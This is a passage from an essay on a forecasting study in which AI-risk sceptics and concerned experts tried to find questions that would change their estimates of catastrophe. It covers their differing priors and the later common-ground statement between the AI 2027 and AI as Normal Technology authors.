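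The sceptics had given this a median chance of 20% and the concerned group 10%. Under Christiano's scoring method, the sceptics gain one bit for giving it twice the probability. They gain nothing on the question of catastrophe, because the participants had said that a "yes" would leave the medians where they stood at the end of the study, at 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the sceptics. The institute does not appear to have polled the 22 participants again, so nobody can check whether such a striking achievement did leave their forecasts of catastrophe unchanged.

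The study itself offers some evidence that people are bad at predicting their own changes of mind. The concerned group expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts. Their median forecast was 20% if the US adopted at least four of twelve proposed policies by 2030, and about 23% if it didn't. Yet during the two-month study, mere attention from politicians and the public helped persuade one of them to drop from 60% to 30%. Rosenberg and colleagues think these answers are inconsistent. But a sudden public reaction in 2023 may have been more surprising than a few laws by 2030 would be, which would justify some of the difference. The experts in Tetlock's long study had the opposite problem and changed their minds less than their own forecasts implied they should.

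The participants' answers also depended on how long they thought about them, which makes their predictions of how they would update hard to rely on. One question asked about two AI disasters within three years of each other, the second at least ten times as bad as the threshold for the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said this would raise the risk of existential catastrophe to 37%. When they spent about an hour on the same question, the median was 17%, which was lower than if the disasters never happened. Individual answers in the longer round ranged from 6% to 90%.

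Writing down these promises can still expose mistakes. One sceptic, whose initial forecast was one in 100 million, said on a call that events in the next seven years had about a 50% chance of changing it, almost certainly upwards. The sceptic then realised that the current forecast was therefore too low, and multiplied it by ten. By the same logic, someone with a forecast of 0.1% would be inconsistent to see more than a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%. This is one reason near-term questions could never have moved the sceptics much on average.

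Outsiders cannot hold these people to their word because the study identifies them only by aliases. Anonymity may have encouraged candour, but a public figure who made the same promises under their own name would have more reason to keep them.

### Disagreements that start before the evidence

Several readers of Astral Codex Ten thought the outcome was predictable. One pointed out that the institute had picked people for their extreme views and then found that they still held those views. This selection explains why the gap was so wide, and it means the result may not apply to people who disagree less. But it doesn't explain why the gap narrowed so little after extensive discussion.

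Another reader cited a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann, which implies that rational people can't knowingly keep disagreeing about a probability. But the theorem assumes they have the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before they saw any evidence, and a third reader replied that these two groups probably had different priors.

A difference in priors can persist even when two people respond to evidence in the same way. Suppose Tara puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and Uri puts it at 1%, and they see something both consider four times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. Tara should move to 50% and Uri to about 4%, which widens the gap between them from 19 points to 46. Tara's odds are still about 25 times Uri's. To reach Tara's original 20%, Uri would need evidence about 25 times as likely in the dangerous world as in the safe one, and few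 events before 2030 would be that informative.

The participants' reasoning suggests that their priors did differ. The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, and thought many things would have to go wrong for everyone to die. The concerned group started from the fate of large mammals after humans arrived, and thought many things would have to go right for people to survive. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary.

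Some of the gap may come from how people express small probabilities. According to a reader of the 2022 tournament's results, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of a percentage. An employee of the institute thought the format would affect superforecasters and experts less, which is plausible, but the tournament had not tested this.

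One study also cannot rule out a better crux. The participants never said how they would react to several surprises at once. If ten unrelated questions each closed 5% of the remaining gap, together they would close about 40% of the original gap. Real questions about AI overlap, so the combined effect would be smaller, but it could still be well above 5%.

### What a map of the dispute is good for

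Rosenberg and colleagues found that both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned group, so the two groups' disagreement did not stem from sceptics doubting that AI would become this capable.

The groups also came closer when the organizers asked about a wider range of harms over a longer period. A reader of Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* found the focus on extinction misleading, because they thought other extremely bad outcomes were several times as likely. When the organizers included a halving of the population and a collapse in human well-being, and extended the deadline by a thousand years, the median forecast was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics. Much of the remaining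 disagreement was about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

This helps anyone who has to decide what to do, because people can agree on a policy without agreeing on a probability. One sceptic wrote that "there should be no difference in the policy response" to a 1% chance and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity.

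Two better-known camps have since tried something similar in public. Kokotajlo's team wrote *AI 2027*, while the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change the world gradually, as earlier technologies did. Narayanan and Kapoor explained in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, why it is hard to find a middle ground between the two views, or to understand one while committed to the other. But after several debates, members of both teams published a joint statement in Asterisk in November 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

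Kapoor (2025) and the others agree mostly on policy. They accept that nobody has solved the problem of aligning AI with human intentions, and that AI should not control critical systems on its own. They want more openness from developers, independent audits of those developers, and governments that are better at tracking what AI can do. They also accept that AI may have an economic impact comparable to the internet's while still failing at some routine tasks in 2029.

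A government could act on most of that list without knowing which team is right. The list is less useful to someone deciding which team to believe, because agreeing on auditing doesn't commit either side to changing its mind after a particular event. The teams could make such a commitment about how quickly AI spreads through the economy. In AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* side disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. Each team could forecast how many hospitals or law firms will hand a given task over to AI by 2028, and publish what it would think of the other's view if the number turned out high or low.
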